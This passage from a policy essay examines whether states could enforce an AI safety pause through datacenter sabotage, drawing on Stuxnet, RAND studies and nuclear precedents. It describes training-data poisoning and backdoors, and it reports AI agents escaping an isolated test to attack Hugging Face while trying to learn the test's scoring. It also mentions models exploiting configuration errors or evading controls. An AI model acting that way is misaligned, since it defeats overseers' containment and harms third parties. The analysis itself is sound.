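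The delay is a better reason to doubt that a rival would bury its datacenters. By their estimate, an underground datacenter would take between four and a half and seven and a half years to build if an ordinary one took 18 months. A rival that began digging when the leader paused could not finish before the leader resumed. It would have to start years earlier, in view of foreign satellites, and Hendrycks and colleagues point out that others could sabotage the site during construction or threaten something else the state valued. A finished bunker would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. The UAE is considering underground or mountain sites mainly for highly sensitive data, such as military information, so it may bury only a small part of its computing power.

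### Dispersal

Spreading datacenters out is quicker than burying them, and the attacks have already pushed owners toward doing so. Four sources told Reuters they expected the UAE's 5-gigawatt campus to become a network of sites across the country, although G42, the Emirati company in charge, said that work was going as planned. Yandex also announced that it was moving to more distributed infrastructure.

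Neither was reacting to MAIM, which is a problem for Hendrycks and colleagues' proposed agreement not to fortify large datacenters. Since 2026, any government near a war has had an innocent reason to harden its datacenters. Leaving them exposed to the other great powers would also expose them to anyone else with drones. States might accept a narrower agreement that allowed defences against drones but banned deep bunkers, since drones would threaten datacenters even if no great power ever carried out a maiming attack.

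Hendrycks and colleagues' advice to build large datacenters far from cities is easier to follow. Remote sites would put fewer civilians at risk, which might make a threat to strike more believable. However, Martin notes that some locations suit datacenters better than others, and a site far from homes may also be far from the power and network connections a datacenter needs.

The leader could also disperse its own datacenters, and a safety pause would be a convenient time to do so because the move wouldn't interrupt any frontier training runs. Dispersing them would make the leader less vulnerable to retaliation and so more able to threaten a strike. But the rival could see the move as preparation to restart training.

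## Could cyberattacks and covert sabotage stop an AI project?

Spreading chips over ten sites makes them harder to bomb, but the sites still share software, and each has staff a foreign intelligence service could recruit. A covert attacker could degrade a model's training, damage equipment, or disrupt power and cooling, and insiders could help with all of these.

Hendrycks and colleagues put covert sabotage near the bottom of their escalation ladder. The attacker can deny it, which leaves the victim some room not to retaliate. Sabotage is also less likely than a missile strike to kill anyone, although an attack on a power station might black out a hospital as well as a datacenter. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarise the argument that maiming attacks of any kind would cost a state far less than trying to win the race through massive investment.

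Covert methods also make it easier for the leader to act. MIRI doubts that states would be willing to use conventional weapons against AI projects, because the attack would be visible to everyone and could have severe diplomatic consequences. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that cyber commands routinely prepare to disrupt rivals' technology, even when the stakes are low. Barnett and Scher are less confident, and ask whether governments, which are slow, would develop the necessary methods in time. If the leader needed a year to get inside a rival's network, it would have to start well before it paused.

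### Going back to a saved copy

The main reason to expect sabotage only to delay a project is that developers keep copies of their work. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) explain in *AI Integrity* that developers routinely save snapshots of a model during training and record how well each performs. If someone damages the model's weights, the sudden drop in performance is noticeable. A model that has become generally less capable also does worse on benchmark tests, so they consider this kind of sabotage fairly easy to detect. MIRI adds that a developer can return to the last good version even if it did not notice the damage immediately.

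The delay is then roughly the time the developer takes to notice the problem plus the time it takes to find and fix the cause. A developer that notices after a week and needs two more weeks for repairs loses three weeks, while one that notices after three months and needs another month loses four months. A saved copy helps only if it is older than the tampering, and restarting with the same corrupted data would repeat the damage.

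An attacker could try to stay hidden by doing less harm, for example by introducing faults into the training infrastructure that slow development. Banerjee and Aarne do not study such attacks but think they are quite plausible, especially in an intense race between the United States and China. With no sudden drop in performance to investigate, the developer might conclude that its research was just going a little slowly. But a fault that slowed research by 10% for six months would delay the project by only about 18 days.

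A backdoor is harder to detect than poor performance because the model behaves normally until it meets a particular trigger, so it can pass its tests. Banerjee and Aarne describe how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text online that entered DeepSeek-R1's training data and later let users get around the model's safeguards. This is one of the few public signs of how vulnerable a Chinese developer might be, but it shows only that an outsider could influence a model, not that one could halt a project.

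Discovering a backdoor could delay a project much longer than a spoiled training run would. In a scenario Banerjee and Aarne set in 2028, a developer takes nine months to discover that its coding model has been inserting flaws into other people's software, and nobody can trust the code written during that time. If a rival's AI systems were building their successors, it couldn't trust any of those successors either. But this kind of sabotage would be a strange choice for a leader that had paused for safety, because it would be planting hostile behaviour in the most advanced AI in the world and hoping that the rival found the backdoor before it did serious harm.

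### What Stuxnet achieved

Stuxnet, a computer worm usually attributed to the United States and Israel, is the best-known precedent for covert sabotage of a strategic technology. According to a chapter published by the Project on Nuclear Issues, the worm took over industrial control systems at Iran's Natanz plant and broke the fragile, outdated IR-1 centrifuges that Iran used to enrich uranium. Its designers wanted to slow or halt enrichment.

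Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges at its Natanz enrichment plant in late 2009 or early 2010, according to *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010), a report from the Institute for Science and International Security, which studies nuclear proliferation. This centrifuge model, the IR-1, often broke in normal operation, but the researchers had expected fewer failures and considered Stuxnet a possible cause.

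Estimates of the resulting delay range from months to more than five years. Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran’s nuclear program?* quotes the security company Kaspersky Lab as saying the worm might have set Iran back five years or more. The Cato Institute, an American think tank, considers early estimates of three to five years exaggerated and cites later assessments that the worm delayed the overall nuclear programme by months.

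The share of centrifuges that Stuxnet damaged depends on which ones are counted. MIRI puts it at 11% of those the worm could have affected, and the Cato Institute at a fifth of the total at Natanz. Both are consistent with about 1,000 broken machines, out of about 9,000 for the first figure and about 4,900 for the second. The second total may be lower because it leaves out centrifuges that Iran had installed but was not yet using.

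In judging Stuxnet's effect, the amount of uranium Iran enriched matters more than the number of centrifuges broken. A later report by Albright's institute, quoted in Iran Times, found that Stuxnet delayed the centrifuge programme in 2010 and helped slow its expansion, but did not delay the build-up of low-enriched uranium. An attack on an AI project could similarly damage chips without delaying the research if the developer moved its work to undamaged ones.

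The institute added that losing 1,000 centrifuges might still have been serious, because Iran perhaps had materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 in all. It had about 9,000 in place and had already lost another 1,000 or so to ordinary breakdowns. Stuxnet would therefore have used up between a fifth and a half of the 2,000 to 5,000 it could still build. A Chinese developer that could not easily buy additional advanced chips would be in a similar position.

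Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, goes further, arguing that Stuxnet may have helped Iran on balance. She considers the evidence of damage circumstantial and the 2009 version of the worm neither very effective nor well timed. According to Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran's nuclear program* (2013), she also argues that the attack exposed weaknesses that Iran might not otherwise have found, and may have led it to improve security. The number of centrifuges rose after the worm's discovery in 2010. This shows that the attack failed to stop the programme, but it is weaker evidence that Stuxnet helped Iran, which might have added centrifuges even faster without it.

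An AI developer would probably be harder to hurt through its equipment than Natanz, a single plant with thousands of identical, fragile machines. MIRI notes that a country's AI chips may be of several designs and belong to several operators, and that staff who noticed an attack could limit the damage with steps as simple as switching off the power. But an AI project consists largely of software, which an attacker can corrupt without breaking any machinery, so Stuxnet is a better guide to how much equipment a cyberattack can destroy than to how much it can disrupt training.

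### Sabotage in tabletop exercises

David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's critique, says he has never seen espionage, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halt AI development in two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*. In these exercises, participants play governments or companies and talk through a crisis. The American and Chinese sides commonly used covert sabotage against each other's AI projects. Both projects slowed down, but neither side gave up, and the result was fairly stable. Abecassis acknowledges that the sample is limited.

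How much a cyberattack delays a project in such an exercise depends largely on what the organisers and players assume, so the exercises are poor evidence about real datacenters. They are better evidence of how people behave under the threat of sabotage. The players knew that their rivals could sabotage them and continued anyway, which MAIM is supposed to prevent. However, they were not risking a real country, so an actual government might be more cautious.

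A safety pause would make an exchange of sabotage less even. When both sides are racing, sabotage slows both, so neither gains much. A leader that has paused has no frontier training run for the rival to disrupt, but the rival could attack its safety research instead. If the leader delayed the rival by a month, and the rival's retaliation made the leader's safety work take a month longer, the pause would also last a month longer. The rival would then make as much progress by the end of the pause as if neither had attacked.

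### Secure against criminals, open to rivals

Barnett and Scher point out that any regime based on sabotage requires the main AI projects to be secure enough to keep their models away from non-state actors such as terrorists, but weak enough for rival governments to observe and disrupt them. Poor security could let a criminal group steal a dangerous model, but states can no longer enforce the red line if security is too good.

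Some level of security may keep out criminals and terrorists but still let states sabotage a project, because governments have far more money, time and skilled people. Banerjee and Aarne expect terrorists to be capable mainly of crude attacks, while states can recruit insiders and exploit software flaws that nobody else knows about. But they also think AI hacking tools could let many moderately skilled attackers do what once took the resources of a state. As this difference in ability shrinks, a developer that wants to keep out criminals and terrorists will have to keep out most states as well.

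Developers have good reasons to improve their security anyway. Banerjee and Aarne want American intelligence agencies to test developers' defences by attacking them, and want the government to publish detailed security guidance. Both are sensible ways to protect a model from tampering, but they would also make American projects harder for China to sabotage. A commenter defending MAIM under Wildeford and Delaney's article lists heavily secured projects among the developments that could undermine mutual vulnerability, and suggests that states should work to preserve it. In practice, a government would have to ask its companies to remain vulnerable to a foreign power's hackers.

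It would be hard to limit what those hackers did once inside. Access that let them disrupt training might also let them copy the model and eliminate the leader's lead. Inspections would be safer, since an inspector can observe a project without being able to change it. But they would provide only the visibility that Barnett and Scher's requirement calls for, and the leader would still need a way to disrupt a project that failed an inspection.

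### Does better AI help the attacker?

Frontier developers still seem fairly exposed. In 2026 Banerjee and Aarne judged that all the main defences against tampering with AI systems, including secure infrastructure and checks on training data, remained significantly underdeveloped. OpenAI's September pause followed a configuration error that its own research model had found and exploited. A skilled intruder might have found the same error.

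Larger models are not necessarily harder to sabotage. Banerjee and Aarne cite experiments by Anthropic researchers in which the number of malicious documents needed to plant a backdoor stayed roughly constant as models grew. Larger models are trained on more data, so their developers have to find a similar number of malicious documents in a much bigger collection.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the advantage could shift to the defender. A well-funded frontier project could use a great many AI systems to find and fix flaws in its software, and better surveillance could make covert sabotage by insiders increasingly difficult. They also note that there have been rather few cyberattacks with a large effect, even in wars involving states with strong cyber forces. If covert methods stopped working, the leader could threaten only missile strikes, a situation they consider dangerously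 unstable.

The same AI workers could also become a new kind of insider threat. Banerjee and Aarne warn that a misaligned AI (one with goals its developers did not intend) might tamper with the training of its successor. A foreign intelligence service that subverted such a system would have an agent with access to the code without having to recruit an employee.

It is therefore unclear which side gains more. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call the balance between offence and defence unknown, and say it matters especially between great powers because neither has vastly more resources. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (2026) lists that balance, how states use AI agents, and how widely attackers obtain them as the three forces that will shape a world in which the agents can run cyber operations on their own. It also notes that states use cyberspace much more for espionage than for sabotage,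 so there is less experience of the kind of attack that MAIM requires.

Whether AI favours attackers or defenders overall, a leader that pauses at the red line loses any advantage in AI used for hacking as its rival catches up. It could make up for this by breaking into the rival's systems early and keeping that access, provided the rival's improving AI did not detect the intrusion before the leader used it.

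### How much delay could a pausing leader count on?

In the earlier twelve-month example, the rival crosses the line after six months and, if nobody opposes it, finishes the pause six months ahead. The table shows what different kinds of covert sabotage might achieve. The durations are illustrative, and the training rows assume all of the rival's frontier research depends on the affected run.

| Covert attack | Delay in months | Rival's lead when the pause ends, in months |
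|---|---|---|
| Power or cooling fails for two weeks | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| A hidden fault slows research by 10% for six months | 0.6 | 5.4 |
| Damage to 11% of chips slows research by 11% for six months | 0.7 | 5.3 |
| Tampering with training costs three weeks, including repairs | 0.7 | 5.3 |
| Tampering with training costs four months, including repairs | 4 | 2 |

Most of these delays are under a month. The exception requires that a developer overlook a serious problem for three months despite monitoring its training closely. This is possible, but a government should not plan on it.

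The leader could keep attacking, but each attempt would probably be harder than the last. Banerjee and Aarne note that even states have a limited supply of unknown software flaws. Suppose each successful attack costs the rival three weeks, the first has an 80% chance of success, and every later attempt is only three-quarters as likely to succeed as the one before. The expected number of successes, however often the leader tries, is

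0.8 + 0.6 + 0.45 + … = 0.8 / (1 − 0.75) = 3.2.

That comes to 9.6 weeks, or a little over two months. The rival would still finish almost four months ahead.

A delay this short is also a weak deterrent. With covert methods, the chance that the leader decides to attack might rise from 80% to 95%. But if only 30% of attacks did enough damage to ruin the rival's bid, and the leader still noticed 80% of crossings, p would be 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.3, or about 0.23. The rival in the original example would hold back only if p exceeded 0.77.

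If the rival's research were running ten times as fast as it does now, a three-week interruption would prevent about seven months' worth of progress at today's pace. The rival would still make nearly four and a half years' worth of progress by the end of the pause, instead of five.

Theft might help the leader more than sabotage would. The commenter under Wildeford and Delaney's article argues that stealing a model's weights counts as a maiming attack because it narrows the gap between the two states. A leader that copied the rival's best model at the end of the pause could make up much of the lost ground at once. But it had paused because it could not make its own model safe, and it would understand the stolen, more advanced model even less.

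A cautious leading state should therefore count on covert sabotage to delay its rival by a few weeks, or perhaps two months if repeated attacks go well. If it had a six-month lead, it could then pause for about seven or eight months and resume level with its rival. To pause for a year, it would need the rival to hold back for other reasons, or be willing to use force that the rival could not mistake for an accident.

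## Would a state carry out the threat?

A government with missiles that can reach a rival's datacenters might still never fire them. The earlier estimates of what would deter a rival assumed an 80% chance that the leader would decide to attack once it had noticed a crossing. That is a bold assumption about a decision no government has yet faced.

Before ordering an attack, a leader would have to believe that the rival is close to superintelligence, that the rival's success would be decisive, that an attack would work, and that waiting would be worse. If each belief is 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance of an attack is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. An 80% chance of an attack would require each belief to be about 95% likely.

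### What the leader has to believe

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a RAND exercise in which participants advised the American president. In the scenario, American intelligence first reported that the Chinese Communist Party had decided on a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI and wanted government support. Participants recognised that they had to judge whether such technical claims were true, and they wanted the government to be able to work out quickly whether AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage. A president would need to be much surer of the answers to bomb a foreign laboratory than to fund an American one.

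Mazarr doubts that success would be decisive. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and at different times in different fields, with many of its benefits taking years to arrive because scientists have to validate discoveries and factories have to make products. If he is right, a president may never face a moment when the only choices are to act or lose. Delaney adds that even a superintelligence would struggle to disable all of a rival's nuclear weapons, partly because states can cut their nuclear command systems off from outside networks. Leaders who trusted their own deterrent would have less reason to start a war. The deterrent wouldn't help against a loss of control, though, since retaliation may not deter an AI that has escaped its makers.

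Mazarr says that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Attacking one frontier campus would be much easier, if the leader knew which campus to hit.

Whether waiting is worse than attacking depends on what the leader expects from a rival that wins. Delaney notes that a state might prefer to catch up, perhaps by stealing the winner's model, and that a winner might decide that subjugating its rivals was not worth the effort. But he finds it hard to imagine a promise that would still bind a state once it had gained such an advantage. He raises the possibility of writing into an AI's specifications that it must not help overthrow foreign governments and must block attempts to build a new AI without that rule. Waiting is also risky because, as Mazarr points out, a state that reached superintelligence before anyone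 attacked it could prevent the attack altogether.

A leader could be less than certain of all this and still attack. Suppose it considers a ruinous war and a rival's superintelligence equally bad. Let d be the chance of disaster if it does nothing, s the chance that its attack works, and w the chance that attacking starts a ruinous war. If a successful attack removes the original danger and a failed one leaves it unchanged, attacking is the safer choice when

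w < sd / (1 − (1 − s)d).

If a leader puts the danger (d) at 30% and the attack's chance of working (s) at 80%, the leader should accept up to about a 26% risk of war. That limit falls to 4% if the leader thinks the danger is only 5%, and to about 1.6% if the attack also has only a 30% chance of working. A leader's willingness to attack therefore depends heavily on the perceived danger, which is what foreign intelligence and domestic experts are most likely to disagree about.

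### The RAND study of preventive attack

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) ask whether AGI could tempt states to go to war, either to secure its advantages or to deny them to rivals. They define AGI as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. They assume rapid progress toward AGI and examine the politics, using a framework of variables that affect the risk of preventive war and three scenarios for how the pressure to attack might build.

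They conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but they think a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent someone else's. The study also appeared as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, and the abstract under that title gives the same finding for preventive attacks, which can include strikes short of war.

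Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, quotes the study's four main variables:

- the kind of shift in the balance of power that a state expects
- how effective the different ways of preventing it would be
- how much they would cost
- whether the state sees conflict with the rival as inevitable, either because there will be a war or because the rival will make excessive demands once it is stronger

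An attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first mover's advantage to last. It is less likely if AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, because a state that is behind has time to catch up. In the extreme case, Burdette and Demelash write, leaders might gamble on an attack if they believe that a rival's AGI would leave them at the mercy of enemies committed to destroying them, and that they could prevent this by force without setting off a general war.

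One of their recommendations is to disperse and harden datacenters and build spare ones, so that an attack would take more effort and achieve less. This would reduce the temptation to strike first, but it would also weaken the threat that MAIM relies on.

Burdette takes a similar view in *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*, an article with Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak that RAND summarises. Preventive war is one of the six ways they discuss.

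A threat to attack could be credible even if the overall probability of war is low. That probability may be low partly because the circumstances that would provoke an attack are unlikely to arise, and a threat that deters its target never has to be carried out. A rival cares about the chance of being attacked if it defies the threat, which could be much higher. Still, researchers who thought governments were eager to strike probably wouldn't have estimated such a low probability of war.

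### Is a paused leader defending a monopoly?

In the usual form of MAIM, a state that is behind attacks the leader to prevent a monopoly. Burdette and Demelash consider this the less likely of the two kinds of attack, which is a difficulty for MAIM. A leader protecting a safety pause would attack a state behind it, so their finding seems more encouraging for the pause than for MAIM in general.

However, if the leader paused before it had AGI, it would have no monopoly to preserve. If it then attacked a rival that was about to overtake it, it would again be trying to prevent a monopoly.

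Timing is a problem even if the leader already had AGI when it paused. In the earlier example of a twelve-month pause, the rival catches up after six months and only then crosses the red line. The leader has lost its monopoly by that point, so to preserve it, the leader would have to attack during the first six months, while the rival was still catching up. The attack that Burdette and Demelash consider relatively likely would thus come earlier than the one MAIM threatens, and a rival expecting that attack would be in danger even if it respected the line.

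The paused leader shares some of a monopolist's motives. If it stopped just short of a recursion, it has seen how capable AI systems are at that stage and probably expects fast change, which is one of the conditions that make an attack more likely. But if it paused to negotiate, it presumably doesn't think conflict is inevitable, which makes an attack less likely.

### Nuclear precedents

Governments have faced a similar choice over rivals' nuclear programmes. In the early 1960s American officials considered several ways to stop China from getting the bomb, including airstrikes and covert sabotage. In July 1963 President Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about joint action, but Khrushchev wasn't interested. Some American officials doubted they knew where all the important facilities were, and some argued that a small Chinese arsenal would do little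 to change the balance of power. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked strike. China tested its first bomb a month later.

Israel did attack when it faced a comparable decision about Iraq. On 7 June 1981 its jets destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before the reactor began operating. Iraq never rebuilt it but expanded a secret effort to enrich uranium, which continued until the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed. Researchers still disagree about whether the strike delayed an Iraqi bomb or made Iraq try harder to build one.

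Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran. In June 2025 Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites and killed several nuclear scientists, and American forces then struck the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and a site at Isfahan. American estimates of how long the strikes set back Iran's nuclear program ranged from a few months to about two years. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar, and suspended its cooperation with international inspectors, who could no longer verify its stock of highly enriched uranium. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in 2026, so the first campaign had evidently not settled the conflict.

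The table also includes the Soviet Union's decision in 1969 about whether to strike China's nuclear facilities, when China had already tested nuclear weapons but had only a small arsenal. During that year's border clashes, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react to such a strike, but the Soviet Union never launched one.

| Attacker and target | Could the target retaliate with nuclear weapons? | Did the attacker strike? | What happened to the programme |
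|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China, early 1960s | No, though the Soviet Union was formally its ally | No | It continued, and China tested a bomb in 1964 |
| Soviet Union and China, 1969 | Yes, on a small scale | No | It continued |
| Israel and Iraq, 1981 | No | Yes | Work on the reactor stopped, but Iraq expanded its secret enrichment effort |
| Israel, the United States and Iran, 2025 | No | Yes | It slowed, by months to about two years on American estimates |

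In these cases, the attackers struck only states that had no nuclear weapons. The United States and China both have them, so a leader that bombed the other's datacenters would be going further than either superpower went against China in the 1960s. The American decision of 1964 is the closest to the one a paused leader would face, because the United States was the stronger state and was trying to preserve its advantage. It held back even though China could not have retaliated with a nuclear weapon. The United States also did not attack the Soviet nuclear programme between 1945 and 1949, when no other country had the bomb.

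Hendrycks and Khoja could reply that the stakes are higher with superintelligence, because they think it might take away a state's ability to retaliate, which China's bomb did not do to America. That is a real difference, but a leader deciding whether to carry out the threat would have to believe in this power before anyone had seen it. American officials decided not to strike China even though they already knew what a nuclear weapon could do.

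Osirak is a poor model for attacking an AI programme, because Israel had a single exposed target whose purpose it felt sure about. But the precedents are more encouraging about what an attack might achieve, since a leader in a safety pause only needs to delay its rival's programme. If an attack on a Chinese project caused a delay of one to two years, the upper end of the American estimates for Iran, the delay would outlast a twelve-month pause.

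Whoever released Stuxnet, however, was willing to covertly damage a foreign nuclear programme in peacetime, and Delaney considers cyberattacks already normal between states. A rival could therefore reasonably expect the leader to hack it but doubt that missiles would follow. But hacking would probably delay the rival by only a few weeks.

### Would governments see the danger in time?

Wildeford and Delaney argue that a state would attack only if it knew that a rival was about to dominate it and if it was willing to risk war to prevent this. They doubt that governments would be confident enough that a rival was about to dominate them, particularly if their own AI was not far behind. One country might gain a decisive advantage because the other failed to understand what was happening. They also expect a bias toward the status quo, because governments regard training an AI as normal and legitimate,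 and firing missiles at datacenters as unacceptable. For MAIM to work, officials would have to start seeing some training runs, or the building of large datacenters, as acts of war.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that security agencies routinely prepare such attacks, and that many American analysts already understand the stakes. They assume Chinese analysts understand them just as well. On norms, they point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also reject the charge by Mazarr and his RAND colleagues that threats of sabotage are "unilateral and coercive". They think that description fits the state bidding for total dominance, and that sabotaging its project would be self-defence.

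They are probably right that agencies will make plans, which matters because a president can't order an attack nobody has prepared. But the analysts who write the plans do not decide whether to use them. Mazarr sees little sign that either government is thinking this way. He says American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, while Chinese experts see a more gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Delaney adds that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence.

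A frightening event could quickly change both governments' minds. But nuclear norms developed after Hiroshima had shown what the weapon did. Under MAIM, states would have to accept attacks on AI projects before any superintelligence existed, without a comparable demonstration.

### Does MAIM need retaliation or attribution?

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that retaliation would be as reliable as it is under mutual assured destruction. They also worry that a maiming attack might itself bring retaliation, and that fear of this would stop a state from launching one. They cite the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, in which the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war.

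Hendrycks and Khoja's reply that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation doesn't address whether a state would dare to strike first, knowing that the victim could hit back. Their own example of nuclear deterrence against cyberattacks makes this worry harder to dismiss. If fear of a nuclear response has helped keep rivals from blacking out the American power grid, it might also keep China from cutting power to American datacenters.

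If the United States paused and used the threat of sabotage to protect the pause, it would be the one that had to attack. Its target, China, also has nuclear weapons and could threaten to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that the United States might resist MAIM by committing in advance to massive retaliation and by making its AI projects harder to observe and attack. A Chinese government determined to continue during an American pause could do the same.

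The difficulty of attributing sabotage is a weaker objection. Wildeford and Delaney warn that advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style and methods, so a victim might not know whom to punish. But Hendrycks and Khoja point out that sabotage can deter without attribution. Poor attribution could even make an attacker bolder, because a victim may hesitate to retaliate if it might hit the wrong country.

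A leading state that has publicly threatened to enforce its pause would find it harder to deny sabotage. If a Chinese training run failed the week after it crossed an American red line, China would need little forensic evidence to blame the United States, which had issued the warning, even though Russia might have a motive too.

### Does pausing show resolve or caution?

The RAND exercises offer only indirect evidence of how a government that had just paused would behave, because their participants had not paused anything. Predd and colleagues report that participants who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity favoured countering China's progress or speeding up America's. Those who emphasised safety risks were drawn to options that gave up some advantage to reach an entente, or understanding, with China. The people most likely to support a pause may therefore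 be among those least inclined to enforce it by attacking. However, the participants were acting as advisers in a discussion exercise, and a president might decide differently. Someone who prefers an entente might also still use force if the other side refused one.

In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) also links fear of shared dangers to cooperation. He adds cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment to his game models of the race and finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation to support nonproliferation.

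But a belief that AI is extremely dangerous could also make a government more willing to attack. Clark describes a trap for government advisers, who may make preventive war more likely by explaining how powerful advanced AI might be. A president who had stopped the country's most advanced AI project because of that danger would have made a large sacrifice and would already have explained the danger to the public. An attack on a rival would also be easier to justify if the rival had refused a limit that the leading state had imposed on itself.

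The leader could instead restart its own project, which would be legal and probably more popular than bombing China. A rival might well expect the leader to abandon the pause rather than start a war to protect it.

Which option is safer depends on why the leader paused. If d is 30%, s is 80% and w is 10% in the earlier formula, the total risk of disaster from attacking is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3, or about 15%. If the leader thinks restarting would bring a 10% risk of disaster from its own project and the rival's combined, it should restart. If its safety problem is so serious that it puts this risk at 25%, it should attack. A threat to attack would therefore be less believable from a government that had paused as a precaution than from one that had seen its model escape from every environment its engineers built.

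The leading state could strengthen its threat by preparing openly. Delaney suggests drawing up contingency plans, so that political leaders who suddenly decide to halt a rival's AI project have better options. The state could also begin with small acts of sabotage, which he thinks would show that it was serious. He observes that China has issued many "final warnings" that had little consequence. A leading state that didn't respond the first time a rival crossed its red line would soon be known for empty threats too.

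Showing the rival the evidence that led to the pause might also help. If Chinese engineers could confirm that the American model had evaded its controls, Beijing would have better reason to believe that the United States would rather attack than restart. Beijing would also have a reason to stop its own project before it ran into the same problem.

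## Could the threat start the war it is meant to prevent?

If the rival believes the threat, it starts to expect an attack, and two nuclear powers that expect attacks from each other can end up in a war neither wanted. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, the RAND critics of MAIM, consider this its worst flaw and fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". In a passage Mazarr quotes in his later essay, they argue that neither side could easily tell when the other's AI had become an imminent danger, so each would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia" and often misread what it saw.

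Mazarr adds that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, when a leader who was unsure could wait because each superpower could retaliate after any first strike. A maiming attack has to come before the rival finishes, so waiting becomes the risky choice.

The risk of accidental war may even be part of what makes the threat work. In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, Kluth borrows an image from the nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling. Two enemies stand in a room full of gasoline, each holding matches. Neither can credibly threaten to light one, because the fire would kill them both, but each can behave provocatively enough to make an accidental fire more likely. Kluth applies the image to the AI race in general, but it also fits the upper rungs of the escalation ladder. A leader who would never deliberately bomb a Chinese datacenter might still deter China by starting a crisis that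 could get out of hand. If the threat depends on that risk, it would no longer deter China once the risk was removed.

### Attacking on a false alarm

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a state that wrongly believes its opponent is training its most advanced AI in a particular datacenter, perhaps because the opponent has started to hide its frontier work. The state considers firing missiles at the datacenter to uphold deterrence.

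During a safety pause, the same mistake might unfold more slowly. Suppose the United States has paused, and China's best laboratory moves its staff to a new site and stops publishing. American agencies can't see inside and conclude that a recursion has begun. The president orders a cyberattack on the site's cooling. But China has not started a recursion, and the site is running a national payments service. China sees an unprovoked attack on its civilians and disables an American datacenter in return. Washington takes the retaliation as proof that China is protecting a recursion, and prepares to use missiles.

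If a state sabotages a rival that it wrongly believes has broken the pause, the rival's response won't correct the mistake, because an innocent state would retaliate much as a guilty one would. Both governments would be acting sensibly on what they believe.

Preparing for an attack is also risky. The leader can sabotage a training run at short notice only if it is already inside the rival's networks. Buchanan and Cunningham (2020) point out that a state that discovers such preparations might strike first, with a cyberattack or conventional weapons. It might also mistake ordinary spying for preparation. Analysts particularly worry about a state discovering during a crisis that its adversary has broken into its nuclear command systems. A leader enforcing a pause would need to spy on the rival's project and prepare to disrupt it, probably through some of the same intrusions, so a rival that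 found one would have good reason to assume it was preparation for an attack.

The evidence on cyberattacks is more reassuring than these scenarios. Buchanan and Cunningham report that studies based on observation, surveys and simulations find little correlation between cyberattacks and escalation. In the exercises that The Republic of Agora (2025) describes, doubt about who was responsible kept players from retaliating quickly. One player said, "we are not sure who to impose costs against". So most covert sabotage would probably not lead to war. But this evidence may not apply to a contest over superintelligence, in which the victim might think its survival was at stake. The victim would also have less doubt about who was responsible if the leader had announced its red line in public.

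### An accident that looks like sabotage

Training runs sometimes fail by accident. Suppose a cooling fault ruins a Chinese run a week after Washington warns Beijing to stay below the red line. Investigators search the laboratory's network and find American spying software installed a year earlier. The software did not cause the fault, but officials who were expecting sabotage stop looking for another cause. China retaliates by corrupting an American laboratory's data. The United States knows it did nothing to provoke this, so it concludes China has decided to attack American AI.

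AI agents have added a newer kind of accident. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a test of their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack and that they had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned message board. Their main aim seemed to be to learn how the test was scored. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI says it did not find out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. AI companies' agents also entered an Australian government portal without authorization in 2026.

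No government treated these intrusions as acts of war. It is an inference that a similar one could cause a crisis between states, but only the target would have to be different. If the same agents had broken into a Chinese AI laboratory while the United States was enforcing a pause, the intrusion would have looked very much like a state operation, because hundreds of them were working together from a leading American company. For a week after the attack, OpenAI could not have told the White House what had happened, so any American denial would have been a guess. The true explanation, that software had been trying to find out how a test was marked, would have been hard to believe.

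Hugging Face is a private company and Australia is an American ally, so neither had much reason to suspect Washington of an attack. Beijing would be less patient, since China's state security minister has already written that American AI poses serious risks to Chinese infrastructure.

Pausing would not necessarily make such accidents rarer. A leader that had stopped training would still need to test its most capable models to find out whether they are safe, and the Hugging Face attack began in a test.

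### Striking before the target is hardened

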